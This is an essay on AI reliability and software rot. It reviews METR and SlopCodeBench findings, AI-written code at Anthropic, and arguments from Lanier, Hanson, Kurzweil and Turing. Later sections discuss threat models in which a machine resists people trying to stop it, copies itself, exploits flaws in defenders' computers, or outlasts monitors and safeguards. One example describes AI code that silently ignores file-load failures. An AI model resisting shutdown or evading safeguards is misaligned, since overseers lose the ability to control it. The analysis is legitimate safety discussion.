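METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Mistakes are easier to recover from in programming, because a program that fails a test usually produces an error message that the agent can read.

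Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that very few of METR's tasks punish mistakes. An agent can fix a program it breaks in a test environment, but it cannot take back a confidential file it sent to the wrong customer. METR's results may therefore overstate how well agents perform when a single mistake can do serious harm.

When a mistake produces no error message, an agent has to judge its own work, and models seem to be weaker at judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two that ranked highest on its index of AI capabilities. Newsroom America reports that in METR's latest tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations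 useful.

### A million steps without an error

If agents cannot reliably catch their own mistakes, engineers can build checks into the system around them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$ moves, or 1,048,575. A model that got 1 percent of the moves wrong would have essentially no chance of finishing without an error.

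The researchers' system, MAKER, gave each move to a separate agent, so no agent had to keep track of the whole puzzle. For each move, it collected several answers from the model and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of any other. If each answer were wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, requiring a three-vote lead would give about a one-in-three chance of completing the puzzle without an error, and requiring a four-vote lead would raise that to about 99 percent.

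MAKER completed all the moves correctly. Most moves were settled after three votes, but a few needed many more, which suggests that the model tended to repeat the same mistake on them. Voting does not help with repeated mistakes, so MAKER also discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, since these were more likely to be wrong.

The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. A known procedure solves it, and a program of a few lines can carry that procedure out. Each agent needs only the current position and the rule for the next move. Each answer is a single move, so it is easy to check whether answers match and count the votes.

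The method would also suit copying a million paper forms into a database, since each entry is a small task with one right answer. It would not suit product design, because nobody can list the steps in advance and two good designs may have nothing in common. METR's typical example of a long task is finding the faults in a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems. An agent working on the hundredth repair may need to know what happened in the first 99, so engineers cannot easily give each step to a new agent.

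### When someone can check the result

Many tasks that are hard to divide still have results that are easy to check. A programmer can run tests on a finished program, and a proof checker can confirm a mathematical proof even if the agent made many mistakes while finding it. The agent can keep trying until a result passes. The failed attempts use time and computing power but don't mislead anyone.

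Retrying helps only if the agent sometimes succeeds. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's roughly two-hour tasks, so even with unlimited retries and a perfect check of each result, it would have completed only about two thirds of them. The user would at least have known from the check which tasks were unfinished.

When no automatic check exists, a person has to review the work, and the agent's value depends on how long the review takes. Suppose an agent attempts a task that would take a person four hours, and succeeds 80 percent of the time. If a one-hour review catches every failure and the person then redoes the failed tasks, the person spends an average of $1 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1.8$ hours per task, less than half the original four. If the review takes three hours, the average is 3.8 hours and the agent saves almost no time.

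## Can AI write and repair the software it depends on?

Agents now write most of the code at Anthropic, including code for training and running later models. Lanier did not expect anything like this, since he doubted people could write software that would start machines designing their own successors. He also thought a self-improving program would not get far.

### Fast layers and slow layers

Software has layers that change at different speeds. An operating system changes slowly, which lets programmers quickly write and replace the applications that run on it. Web pages depend on browsers in the same way. Lanier thought the slow layers usually determine what the whole system can become.

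Some of his colleagues hoped to get around this by running a neural network on Linux, a free operating system, and waiting for faster hardware to make the network clever enough to rewrite Linux. Lanier replied that in every known example, a layer that can change fast "can't change very much". Programmers could quickly write a new applet, a small program inside a web page, but it looked much like other applets.

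Kurzweil answered that programming was speeding up. He said that three or four people could now do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. If that means four people for three months instead of twelve people for twelve months, productivity had grown 12-fold. He also estimated that productivity doubled every six years, which gives 18-fold growth over the same period. The two estimates roughly agree, but both come from his own experience.

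Lanier complained that evolution has only ever been slow. Kurzweil replied that each stage of evolution produces better methods for making the next. By his account, the main body plans of animals took tens of millions of years to appear, *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands of years, and the World Wide Web took a few years.

Genes still change slowly, however. The speed of the web came from new layers on top of them, first human culture and then technology. That fits Lanier's description of layers, but culture and technology also changed enormously, which he said fast layers never do.

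Language models are another counterexample. They mostly run on Linux, as in the scheme Lanier criticised, and none had to rewrite it first. Companies repeatedly replaced the weights while the operating system stayed recognisably the same, and the models went from writing rambling paragraphs to writing programs. Slow-changing layers, such as the operating system, affect how fast and reliably a model runs, but they did not stop it from learning.

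### How much of its own development does AI do?

Claude wrote a few percent of the code Anthropic added to its programs before the company released a preview of Claude Code, its programming agent, in February 2025. By May 2026 the share was over 80 percent, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) puts the figure at over 90 percent for September, citing Anthropic's share prospectus. The prospectus does not state what counts as a contribution, which could be one line or a whole set of changes, or how much of the code is used without human correction.

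The prospectus also states that engineers contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day between July and September 2026 as in 2024. Counting code exaggerates the gain, as Anthropic warned when the typical engineer's figure was eight times. In a poll of its research teams in March 2026, the median answer was that AI had raised the respondent's output about fourfold. By the autumn, employees using the strongest internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

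The models also improved faster, but the speedup was much smaller. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI, chiefly to its use as an assistant to human researchers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check that judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

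Forty-five times as much code is compatible with progress only 1.9 times as fast, because writing code is only part of the work. If a share $c$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/s}$$

times as fast. If coding was half the work and became 45 times as fast, the result is 1.96. The half is only an illustration, but with that share, even instant coding could not more than double the speed. The rest of the work includes deciding which experiments to run and waiting for chips to run them.

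Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Claude did not handle any of the work Anthropic measured entirely on its own, from finding a problem to solving it and putting the solution into use.

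Claude does best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks the new model to speed up the program while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

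Lanier's claim that people could not write software to start the process is therefore out of date. People wrote training programs, and the trained models now do much of the work of developing their successors. But he was right that starting the process would take an unforeseen intellectual achievement.

### Does AI write brittle code?

Lanier thought that programmers' habit of taking short cuts instead of planning ahead might persist "even if non-human agents were writing the code".

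*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to this by making agents extend their own earlier code. It contains 36 problems with 196 stages in all. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later stages require the tool to handle other programming languages, search for patterns in a program's structure, and correct what it finds. An agent that designed its first version only for Python then has a lot to rewrite. At each stage, the agent sees its previous code and a description of what the program must now do, but not the tests or the stages to come.

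None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test in 14.8 percent of the stages. This measure is harsh because each stage repeats the tests from all earlier ones, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. Without the repeated tests, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1 percent of the stages. It passed 66.8 percent when scored only on the behaviour that the description spells out.

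The team also measured how much the agents packed new features into functions, the named pieces of a program, that were already complicated. A function has mass $C\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is its number of lines and $C$ is the number of independent paths through it, which increases with each decision point. Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with $C$ above 10. For example, a program might have one function with 100 lines and $C = 20$, and ten functions with 25 lines and $C = 4$ each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the ten smaller ones have a mass of 20 each, so erosion is 50 percent. Adding another special case to the large function would increase the program's erosion.

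Erosion rose in 77 percent of the runs. The agents' code was twice as eroded as the code in 473 human-written Python projects, and its erosion grew five times as fast. The comparison of growth rates is rough because each stage of a run adds a whole feature, while a recorded change to a human project can be a single line. Telling the agents to write clean code improved their first versions but did not slow the decline.

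These results support Lanier, although the decline may not be permanent. Average erosion fell from 73 percent for GPT 5.2 Codex to 49 percent for GPT 5.5. But it rose from 70 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to 76 percent for Opus 4.7, so a newer model does not necessarily produce less erosion. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied code in actual use by collecting 302,579 changes that AI assistants had made to 6,299 public projects. They ran automatic fault-finding tools on the files before and after each change, then checked whether the new problems were still there in the latest version.

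About 9 percent of the changes introduced at least one problem that the tools could detect. Nearly nine in ten of these problems were "code smells", untidy code that is harder to maintain but may still work. Only about one change in 180 introduced an error, such as using a value that was never defined. In Firecrawl, a popular project, an agent passed on a value named "cache" that did not exist. Like the school's missing check for an empty class, the fault was dormant, because the program would fail only when somebody used that function. It stayed in place for 42 days.

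The most common code smell, which the assistants produced in 41,374 places, was code that catches nearly any error, including errors the programmer had not foreseen. Such code makes programs crash less. In one project, Claude's code ignored every failure to load a file and carried on without a message, so the user might never learn that the data was missing.

Overall, the assistants removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they introduced more errors than they fixed and about one and a half times as many security weaknesses as they fixed. About 23 percent of the problems they introduced remained when the team checked. The study covers only changes by AI, so it cannot show whether people would have done better. The tools used to detect problems raise some false alarms. In a sample, about 86 percent of the reported problems were real.

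Untidy code is only indirect evidence of later problems. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a research review, notes that studies typically infer how easy code is to maintain from its properties instead of measuring the effort of maintaining it. Many of Anthropic's engineers, who maintain code every day, believe that Claude's code was worse than human code at the company in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all of them agree.

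### Why finding flaws outruns fixing them

Claude also repairs software. In April 2026, it made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. In another case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the cause, an obscure debugging option, and confirmed a fix within about two hours, where people would normally have taken two or three days. If machines can do such work, Lanier's "planet of helpdesks" will need far fewer people to staff it.

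Anthropic could use these repairs at once because it controls the software, but flaws in other people's programs take longer to fix. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws that attackers could exploit in some of the world's most important systems. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in defending computers had moved from finding flaws to fixing them.

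Finding flaws is easier to speed up than repairing them. An agent can prove that a flaw exists with a single input that makes the program misbehave, and thousands of agents can search different programs without consulting one another. A repair has to work for every input without breaking anything that relies on the program's other behaviour. Maintainers have to weed out duplicates and false alarms, understand the report and approve the change, and then every user has to install it. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts computers that have not installed it in greater danger.

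If agents report 1,000 real flaws a week and maintainers can fix 200, the backlog grows by 800 a week, and better searching makes it grow faster. Lanier's slow layers are the hardest to repair. A company can replace its own application overnight, but an operating system has millions of users and many programs that depend on exactly how it behaves.

Inside AI companies, checking new code causes a similar backlog. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading other people's code in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to read 45 times as much. Anthropic therefore has Claude review every proposed change before it is merged. When the company applied this review to old changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the review helps, but about two thirds would still have got through. Claude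 may also miss errors in code that Claude wrote, since even models from different companies made the same mistakes in the anti-missile experiment.

People see very little of the agents' work directly. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. Monitoring software flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automatic review, and about 50 of these reached a person.

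Formal verification would check the code without relying on another model's judgement. The proof for the seL4 kernel took people years to write, but an agent could keep trying until the proof checker accepted its proof.

But someone still has to get the specification right. If the agent writes it too, a person has to read it closely enough to notice if it omits a case, such as a class with no pupils.

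### Does software rot?

The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, thinks that repeated repair eventually stops working. In Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Software Rot?*, he defends the hypothesis that systems that adapt to particular conditions tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to new ones. Pluralistic's *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (2026) similarly argues that old code takes more and more effort to keep running until somebody has to rework it completely.

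Lemire (2015), a computer scientist, objected that Hanson gave no mechanism for this. He also pointed to software that had improved with age. Linus Torvalds wrote Linux for one type of personal computer, and after decades of changes by other programmers, it runs much of the internet and underlies Android phones. Lemire called the modern version thousands of times more flexible than the original.

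Hanson replied by dividing a system into content, which people can add or change without changing the rest, and architecture, which is everything else. The architecture becomes harder to change as people fit more content to it. On this view, programs like Linux lasted because their architecture suited a stable problem, and people have to start again when a problem needs a different architecture.

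Hanson's reply is partly true by definition, since he counts something as architecture only if changing it disturbs other parts. But his claim that architecture gets harder to change as content accumulates doesn't follow from that definition, and could be false. Lanier's heart and lung programs illustrate the mechanism that Lemire missed. Each new program that uses a protocol is one more that somebody must rewrite if the protocol changes.

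Elsewhere on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that refactoring, or reorganising a program without changing what it does, seldom stops the rot. The exceptions are mostly small, simple programs, programs in stable conditions, and programs whose owners put in enormous effort. He suspects that people who imagine a machine improving itself indefinitely have not thought enough about rot. In a 2025 interview, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, he still maintained that large programs inevitably rot.

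AI may make rot matter less by making it cheap to start again. Liu and colleagues mention a compiler for the C language to which Claude added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. Suppose a change to a fresh program costs 1 unit, every change makes the next one cost $g$ more, and rewriting the program costs $R$. If the owners rewrite it after every $N$ changes, the average cost of a change is about

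$$1 + \frac{gN}{2} + \frac{R}{N},$$

which is lowest when $N = \sqrt{2R/g}$. The table gives three invented cases. In the last, the program rots five times as fast, the same factor by which the agents' code eroded faster than human code.

| Cost of a rewrite | Added cost per change | Changes between rewrites | Average cost of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,414 | 2.41 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 141 | 1.14 |
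| 10 | 0.005 | 63 | 1.32 |

If rewriting code costs a hundredth as much, owners can accept code that deteriorates five times as fast and still pay just over half as much per change.

The calculation assumes that the new program does everything the old one did. A C compiler is a favourable case, because a public standard sets out what it must do and many existing programs can be used to test it. Most software has no such description, and its users come to rely on behaviour that nobody wrote down. GPT 5.5 failed at least one test at 85 percent of the stages in *SlopCodeBench*, so an agent working only from a description would probably miss some of that behaviour. An owner who rewrites their own software also cannot change a protocol that other people's programs use.

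A company can start over more easily with a learned system than with conventional software. Hanson observes that a system trained in one field usually has more trouble learning a very different one, but the company need not keep retraining the same weights. It can return to a copy it saved before the specialised training, or train a network of a new design on the same text. The text can be reused because nobody wrote it to fit a particular network.

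The ordinary code around a model can still develop faults. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for one error, which hid a deeper compiler fault until they removed the workaround eight months later. Retraining Claude would not have fixed the compiler fault, because it was in the software that ran the weights.

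## Must an intelligent machine be reliable, and is a fragile one safer?

Even the companies that build the most capable models cannot stop them from failing. Some critics take the failures as evidence that the models are not intelligent. Lanier also saw an advantage in failure, because a machine that keeps breaking down could not easily take over the world.

### Turing on mistakes

The mathematician Alan Turing defended machines that make mistakes more than a year before any electronic computer ran a program from its own memory. In his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, given to the London Mathematical Society, he described the ACE, a computer he was designing, and answered an objection based on mathematicians' proof that no machine can correctly answer every question of certain kinds.

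Suppose somebody builds a machine to predict whether any given program will ever print "yes". A programmer can then write a program that runs the machine on its own code, prints "yes" if the machine predicts that it won't, and prints nothing if the machine predicts that it will. The machine must either predict this program's behavior incorrectly or never answer.

Turing thought it unfair to conclude that machines lack a human mathematician's ability to keep looking for new methods. He argued that engineers could let the machine give an occasional wrong answer instead of none, and that mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques. People would probably not give the machine the second chance they give the mathematician. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

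The theorems are a weak excuse for everyday mistakes, such as misreading a neon sign, because a machine subject to them could still answer every ordinary question correctly and fail only on contrived ones.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) gives a better reason for tolerating mistakes. It distinguishes errors of functioning, in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine do something its designers did not intend, from errors of conclusion, in which the machine produces a false statement even though it may be working perfectly. A machine that generalises from examples must sometimes make errors of conclusion, because its examples do not cover everything. People make them too, and Turing gave the example of English children who decide that everybody speaks English.

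The crashes Lanier complained about do not fit either category well. When the school's program divides by zero, the processor carries out its instructions correctly, and the program prints nothing, so its output contains no false statement. People sometimes stop functioning too. An epileptic seizure can completely interrupt a mathematician's work, but nobody thinks less of her proofs because of it.

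Crashes count against a machine's intelligence when they depend on the difficulty of the task. A machine that crashes whenever a problem needs more than three steps cannot solve such problems. If it crashes at random about once an hour, however, an examiner can restart it and ask the question again.

Kurzweil made a broader defence in *The Singularity Is Near*. In an extract that Alan reprints in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, he tells Ray that imperfection is inherent in any complex process, including human intelligence. That is true, but it puts no limit on how imperfect a machine may be. Kurzweil's reply would work against a critic who demanded perfection, but Ray did not demand it.

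Turing also had a reply to anyone who concludes from today's computers that all future ones will crash. He wrote that people see thousands of machines and assume that the limitations of those machines are necessary properties of machines in general. Lanier came close to this assumption when he wrote that computers would not become superintelligent engineers, but he made the claim conditional on the last half century of software being a guide to the next.

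### Smarter machines or lower standards?

Lanier thought people were more likely to be too forgiving of machines. His main example was credit ratings, which people improve by borrowing money they do not need. He complained that everyone kept trusting the rating programs even when personal bankruptcies were widespread despite very low unemployment. "We make ourselves stupid in order to make the computer software seem smart," he wrote. He saw no way to tell artificial intelligence from the acceptance of badly designed software.

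Kurzweil saw standards moving in the other direction. He wrote that once a program can do something, people stop calling it artificial intelligence and treat it as just a useful technique. Both trends are plausible, so what people call intelligent is poor evidence of what machines can do. The New Atlantis notes that Turing expressed his view as a prediction that the public would come to speak of computers as thinking. If the public did, that would fit Lanier's explanation as well as Turing's.

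Lanier doubts the judge, so a better performance in front of a judge cannot settle the matter. Settling it requires a standard that users cannot lower. For example, a credit-rating program predicts who will repay, and lenders can check its predictions by counting defaults. If people who borrowed only to improve their scores default more often than others with the same scores, they have fooled the program. A proof checker is stricter still, since it applies the same rules to every proof. The training program that Claude sped up had to pass the same checks as before, so lower standards cannot explain that result.

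Researchers can also measure how much the users are helping. Suppose a clerk answers 40 letters a day and a program answers 400, but only if each person who writes in spends an extra five minutes filling out a form. Together, those people do about 33 hours of unpaid work a day, which a comparison of the clerk with the program would leave out.

Conversation is harder to test because it needs a human judge. In *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, Turing replaced his single interrogator with a jury. Each jury would judge many times, and sometimes the hidden speaker would really be a man. Including real men would expose a jury that was too suspicious, because the jury would mistake some of them for machines.

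To detect a jury that is too lenient, researchers could include an old, simple program, unchanged, in the test. Suppose juries mistook it for a person in 5 percent of trials when it was new. If today's juries still do so in 5 percent but mistake a new program for a person in 50 percent, the new program is better. If they now mistake the old one for a person in 40 percent, the juries' standards have fallen.

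### How reliable is reliable enough?

A machine that crashes every hour could pass all these tests if somebody kept restarting it, but to do useful work alone, it has to finish the job. If crashes come at random, once an hour on average, and each one destroys all the work done, the machine has about one chance in 3,000 of getting through an eight-hour job without a crash. If it saves its work every ten minutes and restarts by itself, it finishes in about 8 hours 42 minutes on average, plus the time spent restarting.

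It would be much harder for the machine to act for years against people who want to stop it, because nobody would repair it when a restart failed. If it crashed once a day and recovered by itself from 999 crashes in 1,000, it would last 1,000 days on average, or less than three years. Opponents could shorten that by finding inputs that crash it.

A machine could therefore be intelligent and useful, yet too fragile to resist people for long.

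### Bad software as insurance

In Lanier's joke about the Windows crash, the robots "linger pathetically, begging us to reboot them", but his serious version of the argument is mostly about biotechnology. He expected engineers to gain ever finer control over living things, until the quality of their software limited what anyone could do with that control. He thought bad software would make it expensive to extend life almost indefinitely, but that if this became cheap, terrible biological weapons would too. He therefore called the maddening features of computers "the best insurance our species has for long term survival".

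Lanier partly acknowledged a gap in this protection. The very rich could still buy what bad software made expensive, and he feared they might become almost a separate species. By the same reasoning, a rich government could still afford the weapons.

Lanier also considered nanobots, microscopic machines that might spread everywhere. He thought they would most likely run old software, evolve as slowly as living things, or do new things while depending on people, and that people would stay in control in every case. But he left out nanobots that do new things without depending on people, which are the ones his opponents feared. Slow evolution is not very reassuring either. He expected nanobots that evolved at nature's pace to do little for millions of years, but bacteria evolve at that pace, and he had noted how fast they become resistant to antibiotics.

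Lanier was responding partly to Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who feared both intelligent robots and engineered diseases. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that he had spent 20 years trying to make computers as reliable as he wanted, and that they were "not nearly there yet". The Register (2000) reported that he believed more reliable software would make the world safer, and commented that few would disagree. Lanier's essay appeared later that year.

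### Copies that restart

Joy worried mainly that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots could copy themselves. Joy wrote that a bomb explodes only once, but "one bot can become many".

Machines that fail often can still spread by copying themselves. Suppose each machine makes $m$ attempts to copy itself before it breaks down, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. Each generation is then, on average, $mp$ times as large as the last. If nine in ten attempts fail but each machine makes 20 attempts, the number doubles every generation. Starting from one machine, the 30th new generation has about a billion machines, provided they do not run out of materials. Failures reliably stop the spread only if they reduce $mp$ to 1 or less.

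An AI model is much easier to copy than a robot, and it may not need a person to reboot it. Meta's Llama 3 training run, for example, recovered from nearly all its failures without significant help from staff.

However, identical copies share their faults, which is how one CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers. If people found an input that crashed every copy of a hostile machine, that input could work as well as the Windows crash in Lanier's joke. But AI models are now very good at finding software flaws, so a hostile machine might find the fault first, along with many others in the computers people rely on to defend themselves.

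Random crashes also can't be relied on to stop a machine when people need it stopped. A machine that crashes once a day on average has a 96 percent chance of running for any given hour without crashing, so crashes would seldom prevent harm that takes only an hour.

The historian George Dyson thought bad code would lead to sturdier machines. In a reply to Lanier, he argued that crashing programs push software towards the fault tolerance found in molecular biology, which should "unsettle the technophobes" (quoted in McCarty, 2000, *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, a message to an online discussion group). He added that bad code on reliable hardware gives the same results as reliable code on bad hardware. That is wrong, because running identical copies of a program and taking the majority result corrects only the hardware errors.

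Dyson was more convincing about the pressure to improve. Engineers developed automatic restarts and staged releases because programs kept failing, and companies have good reason to make their most valuable machines recover quickly. The protection Lanier saw in fragile software is therefore likely to weaken as machines become more useful.

### When the failure is the danger

A crash is welcome in a robot that is attacking you, but not in a machine you depend on. Joy quotes a passage in which people let machines make so many decisions that turning them off "would amount to suicide". He found it in a book by Kurzweil and still saw some merit in the reasoning after learning that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. If people ever became that dependent, a crash would turn the machines off without anyone deciding to. Machines can also do harm while they keep running, as MCAS did.

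Lanier's credit-rating example makes the insurance he sees in software failures look weaker. If people keep trusting bad software and arrange their lives to suit it, its failures will not keep it from gaining power over them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom McCarty also quotes, proposed a similar reading of Lanier's essay, in which the people Lanier criticised would never build the machines they dreamed of, but taking them seriously could produce something evil instead.

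Many safeguards are software too, including the programs that monitor an AI agent, restrict its access to files and shut it down. Suppose harm occurs only if a dangerous machine works and its safeguard fails. If each works with probability $r$, independently of the other, the chance of harm is $r(1-r)$.

| Chance that each works | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% |
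| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% |

Making all software worse reduces the danger only once it fails more than half the time. Software would have to fail 99 percent of the time to be as safe as software that works 99 percent of the time, and nobody would use software that fails that often. This calculation leaves out harm from accidents, which would make bad software look even worse. It also assumes that the machine and its safeguard are equally reliable, which they need not be. A safeguard can be much simpler than the machine it controls, and engineers may even be able to prove it correct, as they did with the seL4 kernel.

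Fragility protects people from a hostile machine only if the machine needs a long time to do serious harm and cannot recover without human help. People must also refuse to help it, and its failures must do little damage themselves. Lanier's critics need not assume that the machine is especially reliable, but they must explain where the danger comes from. A machine that crashes and recovers is a threat only if it works against people, someone uses it against them, or they rely on it for something important.

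A machine that stops when something is wrong is safer than one that crashes at random. Turing wanted the ACE's programs to keep checking relationships that should hold if all was well. If a check failed, the machine would stop and show which check had failed. Engineers can rely on such a stop only if the checks work.
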